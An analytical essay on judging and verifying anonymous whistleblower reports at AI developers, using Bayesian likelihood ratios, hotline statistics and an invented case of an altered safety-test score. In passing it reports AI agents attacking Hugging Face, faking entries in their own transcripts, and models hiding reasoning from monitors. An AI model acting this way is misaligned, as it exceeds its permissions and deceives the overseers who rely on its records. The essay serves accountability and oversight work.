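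The writer in the invented case heard the story from someone else and also left out her name. Multiplying 6.7 by 0.75 for the anonymity, which would lower the probability to 36 per cent, is correct only if the 60 and 80 per cent figures also hold among people who pass on stories. If almost everyone who repeats a rumour does so anonymously, whether or not it is true, the probability should stay near 43 per cent. A recipient who lowers the probability separately for hearsay, anonymity and vagueness may be counting one weakness three times.

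Specific, non-public detail raises the ratio when a person who was wrong or lying would be unlikely to have it. The original test score does this because few people outside the testing team could guess it. The date of a team meeting adds little, since dozens of employees would know it whether or not anyone altered the score. Even a very precise detail mostly shows that the source had access. It rules out an outsider or someone repeating gossip, but an insider who misread the file would quote it just as precisely.

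Documents can be excellent evidence, but an authentic document may still not support the claim. Suppose the message came with two versions of the results file, showing different scores. Tampering would leave such a pair, say, 90 per cent of the time. But testers also correct honest errors, and if 30 per cent of clean releases leave a pair, then a pair is only three times as likely with tampering as without it. An email from a manager asking for a score below the danger threshold would be much stronger evidence, because it would be rare at a company where nothing was wrong.

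Motive is harder to use as evidence than people tend to assume. A grudge makes an employee more likely to send a false report, but it also makes her more likely to send a true one, because she has less loyalty holding her back. If it doubles both chances, the ratio between them doesn't change. If the recipient doesn't know who wrote the message, the 2 per cent already includes malicious writers, so lowering the estimate because "it could be someone with a grudge" counts them twice.

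Incentives that apply to everyone can still change how much weight an average report deserves. In a laboratory experiment on corporate fraud, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018, *Whistleblower Protection*) found that protecting whistleblowers led to more reports of misbehaviour, but unfounded claims gave prosecutors less incentive to investigate, which weakened deterrence. In the invented case, suppose new protection doubled the chance of a true message to 40 per cent but quadrupled the chance of a false one to 8 per cent. The regulator would learn of twice as many real cases, but each message would raise the probability only to 36 per cent. The experiment tested legal protection rather than anonymity, and a laboratory game is a poor guide to how many false reports a real employer would see.

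A reporter's willingness to answer questions helps because the answers give the recipient more to judge. A liar has to invent further details that fit the first ones. A sincere but mistaken reporter will often reveal the mistake, for instance by describing a different test from the one the company published. The offer to answer is slight evidence of honesty, since a liar has more reason to avoid questions, but the recipient learns more from the answers themselves.

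### Names of other people

The message also leaves out who changed the score and who told the writer. Honest and dishonest writers both have reasons to omit these names, and a dishonest writer who wants to harm a rival will usually name him. The omission therefore hardly affects the ratio, and it should barely change the regulator's estimate unless the regulator knows which kind of writer is more common.

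Withholding a source's name makes a claim much harder to test. Suppose the regulator thinks a story is 45 per cent likely to be true, then learns the name of the colleague who told it and interviews him. There is a 70 per cent chance that he would confirm a true story, because he may be too afraid to do so, and a 7 per cent chance that he would confirm a false one. His confirmation would raise the probability that the story is true to 89 per cent, and a failure to confirm would lower it to 21 per cent. Without his name, the regulator stays at 45 per cent and has to find another way to check.

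The report doesn't name a culprit, and "somebody altered the score" is more likely to be true than "the head of testing altered the score" because it is a broader claim. The regulator can reasonably think it 45 per cent likely that somebody did it while having almost no reason to suspect anyone in particular. If any of the forty people with access to the results file could have made the change, and nothing points to one more than another, each has about a 1 per cent chance of being the culprit.

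### Hotline data on named and anonymous reports

Hotline data give some idea of how anonymous reports turn out. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells hotlines and case-management software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that anonymous reporting works.

In the median organisation, 55 per cent of reports were anonymous. Large organisations tend to have a lower share, so the proportion of all reports is much smaller, at roughly 28 per cent when calculated from NAVEX's figures for 24 types of problem. In the median organisation, reporters returned to the system at least once after 31 per cent of anonymous reports, up from 26 per cent a year earlier but below the 2019 peak of 36 per cent. Since most anonymous reporters never come back, an investigator who gets no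 reply to a question shouldn't read much into it.

NAVEX's median substantiation rate was 50 per cent for named reports and 34 per cent for anonymous ones. If investigators were always right and both groups reported the same kinds of problem, the odds that an anonymous report is true would be about half those for a named one. In the invented case they are three-eighths (7.5 against 20), which is a somewhat harsher discount for anonymity.

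But the substantiation rate can differ from the share of reports that are true. An organisation investigating itself may overlook a true claim, by mistake or on purpose. A partly correct report counts as substantiated, even if it exaggerates. NAVEX also leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information, and anonymous reports probably end that way more often. If 40 of 100 anonymous reports ended that way, a rate of 34 per cent would describe only the other 60 and would not show how many of the 40 were true.

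Named and anonymous reporters also report different problems. Investigators substantiated 83 per cent of reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property, and only 7 per cent of those reports were anonymous. For discrimination, which is harder to prove, the substantiation rate was 32 per cent and the anonymous share 40 per cent. Some of the gap in substantiation rates between named and anonymous reports must come from this difference in subject, and NAVEX does not adjust for it.

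The figures for reporting channels also suggest that anonymity alone does not explain low substantiation rates. In the median organisation, 71 per cent of reports made through a website were anonymous, compared with 50 per cent of those made by telephone hotline. Yet the substantiation rate was higher for website reports, at 39 per cent compared with 33 per cent. People may give clearer accounts in writing than by telephone. Reports through other channels, many of them made in person, were almost never anonymous and had a substantiation rate of 60 per cent, but someone reporting in person can also answer questions on the spot.

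Confirmation rates also vary with who counts them. *Whistle‐blowing to internal auditors*, an older survey of 129 chief internal auditors at US manufacturing companies, found that investigation had confirmed 65 per cent of the complaints the auditors received. The median for all reports in NAVEX's data was 44 per cent.

None of these figures is a good estimate for a safety report at an AI developer. Retailers and healthcare organisations are the most heavily represented in NAVEX's data, and no category covers dangerous-capability tests. In the nearest category, product quality and safety, investigators substantiated 69 per cent of reports, but only 18 per cent of reports were anonymous.

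### How investigators rate unsigned reports

In experiments, people who investigate complaints for a living seem to trust an unsigned report less than a signed one. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011), which drew press coverage for this finding, no longer counts as evidence. It described an experiment with 83 members of company audit committees, which oversee financial reporting for the board. The members supposedly gave an anonymous allegation less credibility and fewer investigative resources than a signed one, and did the same with allegations that threatened their own reputations.

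The journal retracted the paper in 2015. According to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), James Hunton's university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies. He had also generated the data for this paper and did not provide support for them when asked. His co-author, Jacob Rose, requested the retraction. Nobody can confirm the data, though they have not been proved false. At least one online index still carries the abstract without mentioning the retraction, so readers may well come across the finding without learning that it was retracted.

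Better evidence comes from Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012), in *Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*. They gave 79 heads and deputy heads of internal audit a report alleging financial misconduct. Participants told that the source was anonymous found the report significantly less credible than those told that the source was known. Rose also co-authored the retracted paper, but the doubts about that paper concerned data that Hunton had collected.

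The article closely resembles an experiment that Cynthia Guthrie ran for her doctorate with 94 heads and deputy heads of internal audit. It probably uses much of the same data, so the two shouldn't count as separate confirmations. In *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source*, Guthrie (2008) found the same loss of credibility, but the participants did not assign significantly fewer resources to the anonymous report. Their comments suggested that they deliberately set their doubts aside and meant to investigate fully. Guthrie contrasted them with the less diligent committee members in an earlier version of Hunton and Rose's work, but that comparison is no longer reliable.

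The experiment can't show whether the auditors were right to believe the anonymous report less, because the allegation was made up and there was no true answer to compare with their ratings. Under Bayes' rule, anonymity should lower belief in a report if mistaken or malicious people report anonymously more often than truthful ones. NAVEX's lower substantiation rate for anonymous reports fits that, but it also fits other explanations. It seems defensible to believe anonymous reports moderately less, but not to dismiss them all, since investigators confirm about a third of those they resolve.

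Part of the discount may have come from being unable to talk with the reporter. Young, Courtney and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*, asked investigators to evaluate simulated exchanges with a whistleblower. When the whistleblower could only send a report, the investigators found an anonymous one less credible than an identified one. When the two sides could exchange messages, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though this doesn't prove that it vanished. The study also received support from the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for whistleblowers. Still, the result suggests that recipients have less reason to discount an anonymous report when they can question the reporter. As in Guthrie's experiment, the investigators assigned similar resources to anonymous and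 identified reports.

The auditors applied a second, more worrying discount. They gave less credence to an allegation that someone had exploited serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls than to an allegation that someone had got round the controls. Internal auditors are partly responsible for finding such weaknesses, so the first allegation reflected badly on them. The discount could be innocent, because an auditor who has tested the controls has some evidence that they work. But it is also convenient for auditors to disbelieve a report that their own department failed. Guthrie and her co-authors found that the auditors nevertheless assigned more resources to the embarrassing allegation, although the doctoral study had found no significant difference.

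An AI developer's head of testing might receive a message saying that someone altered a test score under her supervision. Her confidence in her team is evidence against the report, but someone with less at stake should decide how much weight that confidence deserves.

### Several reports with one origin

A second and third report can raise the probability quickly if the reports are independent. Suppose each has a likelihood ratio of 3. The ratios of three independent reports multiply to 27, which raises a starting probability of 10 per cent to 75 per cent. If all three writers are repeating one rumour, the second and third reports add nothing, so the ratio stays at 3 and the probability reaches only 25 per cent.

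Independence here means that, if the claim is false, one person's mistaken report does not make the next person's more likely. Gossip breaks this condition, but reports from people who have never spoken to each other can break it too.

Suppose three engineers check the same results file, and each has a 60 per cent chance of reporting tampering if the file shows two different scores. Tampering would leave two scores in the file, but if nobody tampered with it, there is still a one-in-three chance that an honest correction did the same. Each engineer is therefore 60 per cent likely to make a report if there was tampering and 20 per cent likely if there was not, which gives one report a likelihood ratio of 3. Three reports together, or even a hundred, would have the same ratio, because a correction that misled one engineer would mislead the others too. For stronger evidence, the recipient needs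 somebody who has seen something else, such as the log of the original test.

Anonymity makes this problem worse, because someone who receives three unsigned messages may not know whether three people wrote them. A long set of complaints can also come mostly from one person. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, relied heavily on one colleague's material in his 2023 case against Sam Altman. Shared phrases and mistakes suggest that reports have a common origin. Reports that agree on the main point but describe different tests or different days are more likely to be independent.

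### The two dozen sources in the Axios article

On 24 November 2026 Mills cited more than two dozen unnamed sources on the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. It would be wrong to treat them as independent sources with a likelihood ratio of 3 each, because twenty-four such ratios multiply to about 282 billion, which would make almost any claim practically certain.

The number of sources is good evidence that many insiders hold the view, because it would be very hard to find two dozen people at or near two companies who describe the same alarm among staff if hardly anyone felt it. But the number doesn't show what share of employees feel that way, because worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist, and some of the sources on the debate over training new models work outside the two companies.

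The sources are much less independent on whether the view is right. Researchers at one company see the same test results, attend the same meetings and read each other's messages, so a test that makes a model look more dangerous than it is will mislead all of them. Two companies with separate models and tests offer perhaps two partly independent bodies of evidence. At a ratio of 3 each, the combined ratio would be between 3 and 9, however many people spoke to Axios. These figures are also illustrative, but the gap between 9 and 282 billion is the reason to ask what each source saw.

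The sources also disagree with one another. Some think researchers can solve the problem of controlling these models, while others doubt it and want the companies to stop training new ones. Their number is better evidence for the point they share, that nobody has a technical solution yet, than for either forecast. It matters most for the factual claim that models have hidden their reasoning from monitors. That claim would be hard to dismiss if several people saw this separately, in different tests, but the article does not make clear how many did.

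Named people have said related things. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and notes that Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. Because they are named, others can hold them to their words, and admitting a danger can hurt an executive. But they draw on much the same internal evidence as the unnamed sources, and warning that a model is powerful also helps advertise it.

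In reply, OpenAI cited its new safety requirements and Anthropic cited its training delays. Anthropic's spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Neither company denied, in the replies Axios printed, that employees are alarmed or that models have misled monitors. A flat denial would have counted somewhat against the sources, but the lack of one counts only a little in their favour, since companies often avoid discussing unreleased products. The replies are relevant to the fear that executives will put profit first, because a real delay costs money. Outsiders would need to know how long the delays were and what the new requirements have actually stopped to judge how much the replies weigh against that fear.

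Later coverage added reactions but little evidence. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* repeated the claims and quoted the commentator Andrew Curran, who said that attitudes among people he knew at AI laboratories had begun to shift in June. Some of those people may be among Axios's sources, so his remark may not be independent evidence. Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the next year and described the alarm as nearly universal, which two dozen people can't show. Representative Greg Casar said that the public should "hear directly from these employees". A congressional committee could ask each of them, even in private, which model and which test they had in mind, to find out how many separate observations there were.

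## How a report can be checked without exposing its author

Checking an anonymous report can reveal who wrote it. Every question investigators ask, file they request and person they interview gives the employer a clue about what the author knew. The order of the steps matters too, because people can start hiding evidence once the company learns of the inquiry. In the invented case, the regulator begins with no names, only a secondhand message and an estimated 45 per cent chance that somebody altered the test result.

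### Receiving the report and questioning its author

A secure reporting page collects as little as possible. It runs outside the employer's network, asks for no name and removes hidden data from attachments, which can include a document's author or the time and place of a photograph. Only two or three people should read the original message. Everyone else can work from a summary in plain words, so they can't compare the reporter's writing style with old emails. Because a summary can distort details, investigators should check any detail they rely on against the original.

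Anyone checking a report should never show the company a document that the author supplied. The employer may have given each reader a slightly different copy, and the differences would reveal who passed it on. Asking the company for its own copy is safer.

A two-way channel lets investigators question someone whose name they don't know. When the author submits the report, the system creates an inbox and gives her a random code, which she later uses to read and answer their questions. The European Commission's tool for AI concerns has such an inbox.

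Open questions work best, because a liar asked whether it was the virus test on 3 June can just agree, but one asked which test it was and how she knows has to supply the answer. The regulator should also ask the writer which details would identify her, because she probably knows best who else was in the room. In the invented case, she could encourage her source to open his own inbox. The regulator could then question him about the change he may have seen, and both could stay anonymous, although the regulator couldn't be sure that the two inboxes belonged to two people.

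NAVEX's hotline data showed that most anonymous reporters never check back after filing a report, so investigators should ask their most important questions in the first reply and plan some checks that don't need the reporter's further help.

An insider can also report through a lawyer, an option Beri and Baker recommend for AI whistleblowers. The lawyer knows the client's name, passes on the report and relays questions. She can confirm facts that the regulator would otherwise need a name to check, such as whether the client worked on the testing team. She can also remove identifying details and advise on whether sending a document would break the law. AIWI urges insiders to get legal advice before they speak, whether or not they plan to give their names.

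Advice services such as AIWI's can put an insider in touch with experts before she accuses anyone. An engineer who has found two different scores might learn that scores are routinely corrected. But the expert may need confidential details to give a useful answer. A lawyer, whose duty is to the client, may leave out a doubt that weakens the report. An adviser who isn't a lawyer may have no legal right to keep the insider's name from a court. Every intermediary who knows the name could also reveal it by accident.

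### Splitting the message into claims

"Somebody altered the result" contains several claims, and investigators can check most of them without mentioning the accusation.

| Claim | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The score changed | Earlier versions of the results file, backups | The testers corrected a mistake |
| It changed after the testers had signed off | Sign-off email, times at which people saved the file | The team agreed on a late correction |
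| The new score was wrong | Raw test outputs, a repeat of the test | The marking rules had changed |
| Executives relied on the new score | Papers for the release meeting | They had seen both scores |

Checking each claim in the message separately prevents one error from discrediting the whole report, since the writer may have the date wrong and still be right about the score. It also lets investigators start with questions that many people could have prompted and leave any detail that only five people knew until last. The risk is that they miss a pattern, because a late change, a missing note and a hurried meeting may each look harmless alone.

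### Preserving and requesting records

Before contacting the company, investigators should collect what they can elsewhere, such as published test reports, saved web pages and data held by outside evaluators. A regulator can then, if authorized, order the company to preserve its records. If the order covers every dangerous-capability test on every model for the past year, its wording won't reveal the allegation. A board can ask someone outside the testing department to copy the backups.

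Some of the records needed to check a report may already be gone when it is made. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 67 per cent of whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but a company may delete routine logs after a few months. The wrongdoing was still going on in 80 per cent of cases, so newer logs might have shown the same conduct. They would not show a one-off act, such as altering a single score. METR, the outside evaluator, has called on AI companies to log incidents of AI misbehaviour systematically, according to The Decoder. Such logs would also help anyone later checking an insider's account of an incident.

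A regulator should request documents by date and category rather than by person. If it asks for a single file saved on a particular evening, the company can guess both the allegation and its likely source. Asking for all the results files from March and April is safer. The regulator can also send the same request to several developers, so that none of them knows which company the report was about. But broad requests take a lot of work to answer, and a company may offer its own selection of files instead.

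METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much selected evidence can leave out. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. It first gave them about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. OpenAI chose these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion.

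The investigators tested whether their set of transcripts was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from a separate copy of those the agents had sent one another, then searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI ran a larger version of the same check and concluded that the set held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

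OpenAI then used a simple rule, based on dates and the name of the message board, to select and supply 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. A new sample indicated that the agents in the combined set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. METR learned only from this fuller set that some agents had successfully faked entries in their own transcripts. OpenAI may not have meant to mislead with its first selection, since searching for signs of an intrusion is a natural way to study one.

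A regulator could use the same method in the invented case. It could pick twenty tests at random from the testing team's calendar and ask for the results file from each. Missing files would show that the company's selection was incomplete.

### How a search changes the estimate

Suppose the writer replies through her inbox that somebody saved a new version of the results file after the testing team signed off. The regulator requests two months of files, and the save times confirm the late save. The regulator would find a late save 90 per cent of the time if the claim is true, and 20 per cent of the time if it is false, because testers sometimes correct honest mistakes late. The likelihood ratio is 90/20, or 4.5, which raises the probability that the claim is true from 45 to about 79 per cent.

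If the regulator had found no late save, the ratio would be 10/80, or 0.125, and the probability would fall to about 9 per cent. Finding nothing would lower the probability this much because tampering would nearly always have left a trace.

An empty search is weaker evidence against the claim when the records may be incomplete. Suppose the company routinely deletes half of its save records, and the regulator can't tell whether the one it needs ever existed. The regulator's chance of finding a late save halves, to 45 per cent if the claim is true and 10 per cent if it is false. An empty search then lowers the probability that the claim is true from 45 per cent to only 33 per cent. If the regulator knows that the record is gone, and that the company deletes records just as often when nothing is wrong, that probability should stay at 45 per cent. If somebody deleted the record after receiving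 an order to preserve it, the probability should probably rise.

A backup showing the same late save would add very little to the 79 per cent, because an honest correction would leave one too.

### Interviewing the team and repeating the test

Investigators can avoid singling out the author by interviewing everyone who had access to the file. In the invented case, they would ask all forty people the same questions and spend about the same amount of time with each. They might ask how a score gets from the test to the release report, and whether the person has ever seen a score change after sign-off. An author who belongs to the team can then describe what she knows under her own name without admitting that she sent the message.

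Checking a report through interviews works poorly in a team of five. The author may have to choose between lying and revealing that she wrote it, and colleagues will discuss their interviews afterwards. The company may also decide who is available for interview.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a related method. Anthropic had answered a written checklist about one of its models, and METR wanted to question employees who hadn't seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time of publication, and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence, and people who volunteer may differ from those who are afraid to.

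An outside evaluator can repeat the test without a witness, and rerunning the company's whole set of dangerous-capability tests would keep the biology test from standing out. A biology result indicating much greater danger than the published one would support the claim that the published score was wrong, although it wouldn't show who changed the score or why.

The evaluator needs the same version of the model, which can be hard to confirm. According to AIWI's case summaries, insiders said in 2025 that OpenAI had safety-tested earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. Anonymous Meta engineers said the company had submitted a specially optimised version of its Llama 4 model to benchmarks. The evaluator also needs enough time. OpenAI's testers said that in one six-month testing period, dangerous capabilities had emerged only after two months. A three-day repeat that found no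 problem would therefore be weak evidence against an insider's report.

### Published statements and the reply of the accused

Comparing a report with what the company has told the public carries almost no risk for the author. The regulator can check whether the published score matches the one in the file, or whether the company said it had made no late changes. Figures from outside the company are better still. When xAI workers described users' requests for child sexual abuse material, a useful comparison was the number of reports xAI had filed with the US clearing house for such material. According to AIWI, xAI filed none in 2024, while other companies filed 67,000 reports related to AI. The figure doesn't prove what the workers saw, but nobody had to question them to get it.

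Many public statements are too vague to contradict, and a false one may be an honest mistake. On METR's checklist, Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A specific follow-up question exposed the error without an insider having to accuse anyone.

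METR also asked whether there had been any whistleblowing about the risk report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of violations of its safety policy related to sabotage risks. That answer can't cover anyone who stayed silent or went to someone else.

The accused should see the save times, but not the message, and reply after the records are safe but before the investigators reach a conclusion. Suppose the head of testing produces a note, dated before the late save, that records a marking error. If such notes exist for 60 per cent of honest late corrections and 5 per cent of dishonest changes, the probability of tampering falls from 79 to about 23 per cent. Investigators need to check when she wrote the note, since someone who can change a score may also be able to backdate a note.

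A person accused in an anonymous report may guess who wrote it when she replies. Investigators should neither confirm nor deny any guess, even a wrong one, because ruling out one person narrows the list. If they can't explain part of the accusation without revealing who made it, they have to ask the author for permission or leave that part out of their findings.

### What METR could verify at OpenAI

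Most of these steps require access that the company controls. METR's investigators had unusually good access for outsiders. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the planned two days. They saw about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could therefore establish from records, rather than from OpenAI's summary, that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

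Other matters were harder to check.

| Matter | What the investigators had to go on |
|---|---|
| Whether agents had edited the message board | They found no successful edits, but agents had gained administrator access before OpenAI copied the board |
| Whether OpenAI had removed anything from the transcripts | OpenAI attested that it had not, and they noticed no sign that it had |
| Messages from before 6 July | OpenAI attested that replacing a storage system had erased them |
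| Behaviour of the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents | They could not run it, because OpenAI had deactivated and restricted it |

The investigators also couldn't read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts. Without that help, an investigation of this size would have taken far longer. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR reports that they made errors, including missing a large amount of data for one early chart, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying.

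OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope, so the investigators had no mandate to check whether executives had ignored employees' warnings about monitoring, as the House members' letter later alleged. Even a thorough outside investigation can fail to test an insider's main claim if the agreed questions don't cover it.

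OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited the public version to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version contained over a hundred. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This assurance is valuable because METR saw both versions, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

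METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledges that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI later dismissed METR's technical contact, which may make employees slower to help the next investigators.

### Silent exit and working relationships

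For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR received access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. They had no right to approve the public report, and METR describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

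Any participating company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell from the published list of four companies whether a fifth took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR noted this explicitly only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

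METR acknowledges that its relationships with the companies affected its reporting. Because it needs their cooperation, it objected to relatively few redactions and avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

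If such a document describes the same problem as an anonymous report, that is fairly strong evidence for the report, because METR published it despite these pressures. The problem's omission is much weaker evidence against the report. METR may not have asked, the company may have redacted the answer, or the problem may not exist.

Regular reviews could protect an author. If METR asked all four companies whether anyone had changed a test score after sign-off, none would have reason to think one of its employees had complained. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026.

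### Allegation escrows

All of these checks begin after somebody has sent a report. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a way to help people who will speak only if they aren't alone. Its main example is sexual harassment, where the first person to complain may face the accused's counter-attack alone. Under the proposal, she deposits her allegation with a trusted intermediary, which keeps it sealed until a set number of further allegations against the same person arrive. The intermediary then forwards them all to an authority the depositors have agreed on and starts a complaint on their behalf. The depositors share the risk, but they don't remain anonymous to everyone.

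Someone who deposits a complaint in an allegation escrow doesn't know whether anyone has complained before her. That should make copycat allegations less likely, and if two people independently describe the same unusual conduct, each account makes the other more credible. Ayres and Unkovic acknowledge that this fails if the depositors collude. They also warn that some deposits will never be matched, so they would let depositors report directly as well. Nobody had put an allegation escrow into practice when they wrote. Nebraska had tried a related scheme that matched sealed settlement offers from the two sides of a lawsuit. Litigants deposited 252 offers, and only one case settled that way.

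Small teams are a serious problem for an AI escrow. Suppose each witness has a 5 per cent chance of reporting directly and a 30 per cent chance of depositing a report in an escrow that opens once it holds two. With five witnesses, the escrow raises the chance that the authority hears about the problem from 23 to 47 per cent. With only two, it lowers the chance slightly, from 10 to 9 per cent, because both have to make a deposit. If the escrow opens, a manager can easily guess who made the reports.

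Deciding what counts as a match is also harder than in a harassment case. The writer in the invented case doesn't name the person who changed the score, so the escrow would have to match reports by model, test or date. A rule that is too broad may pair an allegation of tampering with a complaint that the tests were rushed, while one that is too narrow may miss two descriptions of the same change. Somebody may have to read the sealed reports and judge whether they match, but Ayres and Unkovic note that existing information escrows usually try to leave the intermediary no discretion.

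Even correctly matched reports can be misleading, since both depositors may have misread the same file or heard the same rumour. The escrow hides their deposits from each other, but they may have discussed the concern before depositing.

Waiting for a match can be dangerous too. If only one engineer knows that a model failed a safety test, an escrow could hold her warning until after the model is released. She would do better to send it directly to a regulator through a two-way channel or a lawyer.

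## How much evidence each official step requires

The evidence an official body needs before acting on an anonymous report rises with the harm the action would do if the claim were false. Some responses would hurt nobody, while others can end a career. In the invented case, the regulator put the chance that somebody had altered the test result at 45 per cent when the message arrived, and at 79 per cent after finding that somebody had saved the file late. Whether either figure is high enough depends on what the regulator wants to do next.

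### Seven steps, from a log entry to a sanction

The names of the standards differ between countries and statutes, but the order is much the same everywhere.

| Step | Usual standard | Can an unnamed source alone meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Log the report | None | Yes |
| Make preliminary enquiries | The claim is within the body's remit and specific enough to check | Yes |
| Open an inquiry | Reasonable suspicion or a similar test | Sometimes, if the report is firsthand and detailed or comes with documents |
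| Use compulsory powers | For records, often only relevance to a lawful inquiry; for a search, usually probable cause or reasonable grounds | Sometimes for records, rarely for a search |
| Issue an urgent order | Evidence of a serious and imminent danger, weighed against the cost of the order | Rarely |
| Make a finding | More likely than not | No |
| Impose a sanction | More likely than not for most civil penalties, higher for some grave ones, beyond reasonable doubt for crimes | No |

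Logging a message takes a few minutes and is worth doing even when the message is vague, because a later one may match it. Preliminary enquiries are the checks that need no legal power, such as reading the published test report or asking the writer which test she means. Opening an inquiry commits staff, and the company will usually learn of it.

US regulators can often force a company to hand over records with little evidence of wrongdoing. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate merely on suspicion that the law is being broken, or just to assure itself that it isn't. Searching a company's office is more intrusive and generally requires a warrant and more evidence.

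An urgent order might keep a model off the market for two weeks. The regulator has to decide before anyone has proved the claim, so the order should be short and easy to reverse, and the company should have an early chance to challenge it. A finding, which is an official conclusion that something happened, can damage a person's reputation even if no penalty follows.

"More likely than not", which lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence, means a probability above 50 per cent. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* describes two higher standards. Clear and convincing evidence must make a fact "highly probable", and proof beyond a reasonable doubt must leave jurors "firmly convinced" of guilt.

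The lower standards are harder to put into numbers. *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, a survey of US judges, found that they gave widely varying percentages for reasonable suspicion and probable cause. On average they put probable cause at almost the same level as the preponderance of the evidence, although the law treats probable cause as easier to meet. A regulator who knows only the name of the standard therefore has little guidance on whether a 45 per cent probability is enough. It helps to work out how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

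### Two thresholds

Suppose an inquiry would cost $100,000, including the burden on the company, and could avert $2 million of harm if the claim is true. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, the expected benefit is *p* × $2 million. The inquiry is worth opening when that exceeds $100,000, which gives the action threshold:

*p* > cost of the inquiry ÷ harm it could avert

Here the harm is twenty times the cost, so the threshold is 5 per cent. At 45 per cent the expected benefit is $900,000, nine times the cost, so the regulator should open the inquiry.

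The formula counts only the harm that the inquiry could prevent. If investigators had a one-in-four chance of establishing the truth in time, the expected benefit would fall to a quarter and the threshold would rise to 20 per cent, which the invented case would still meet.

Before any message arrived, the regulator already put the chance of tampering at 10 per cent, above the 5 per cent threshold. If that estimate was right, the formula implies that the regulator should have been checking test results at every release without waiting for an insider. A regulator with too few staff for that has to count the other inquiries it gives up as part of the cost. If they bring the full cost to $400,000, the threshold rises to 20 per cent, which the regulator's estimate exceeds only after the message arrives.

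The same reasoning applies to an urgent order. If a two-week delay would cost $1 million and could avert the same $2 million of harm, the threshold is 50 per cent. The message doesn't meet that threshold on its own, but it does when combined with the late save.

A sanction needs a different formula because there are two ways to go wrong. The regulator may punish someone who did nothing, or fail to punish someone who did. The expected cost of imposing a sanction is (1 − *p*) multiplied by the cost of a wrongful one. The expected cost of holding back is *p* multiplied by the cost of a missed one. The sanction is justified when holding back would cost more, which rearranges to:

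*p* > cost of a wrongful sanction ÷ (cost of a wrongful sanction + cost of a missed one)

If a wrongful sanction is four times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80 per cent. The invented case falls just short at 79 per cent. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 per cent, the ordinary civil standard. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, and that ten-to-one ratio gives a threshold of 91 per cent.

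The gap between 79 and 80 per cent is too small to rely on. The 79 per cent figure depends on the assumption that a late save would turn up in 20 per cent of cases where the claim is false. If the true share were 18 per cent, the probability of tampering would be just above 80 per cent and the sanction would pass. When a case is this close to the threshold, the sensible response is to look for more evidence.

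### Claims of catastrophe

The inquiry formula seems to fail when the alleged harm is enormous. Suppose someone claims in a message that an altered test has hidden a danger that could do $2 trillion of damage. An inquiry costing $100,000 would be worth opening at a probability of one in twenty million, and almost any message would qualify. If that is right, anyone could trigger an investigation by describing a large enough disaster.

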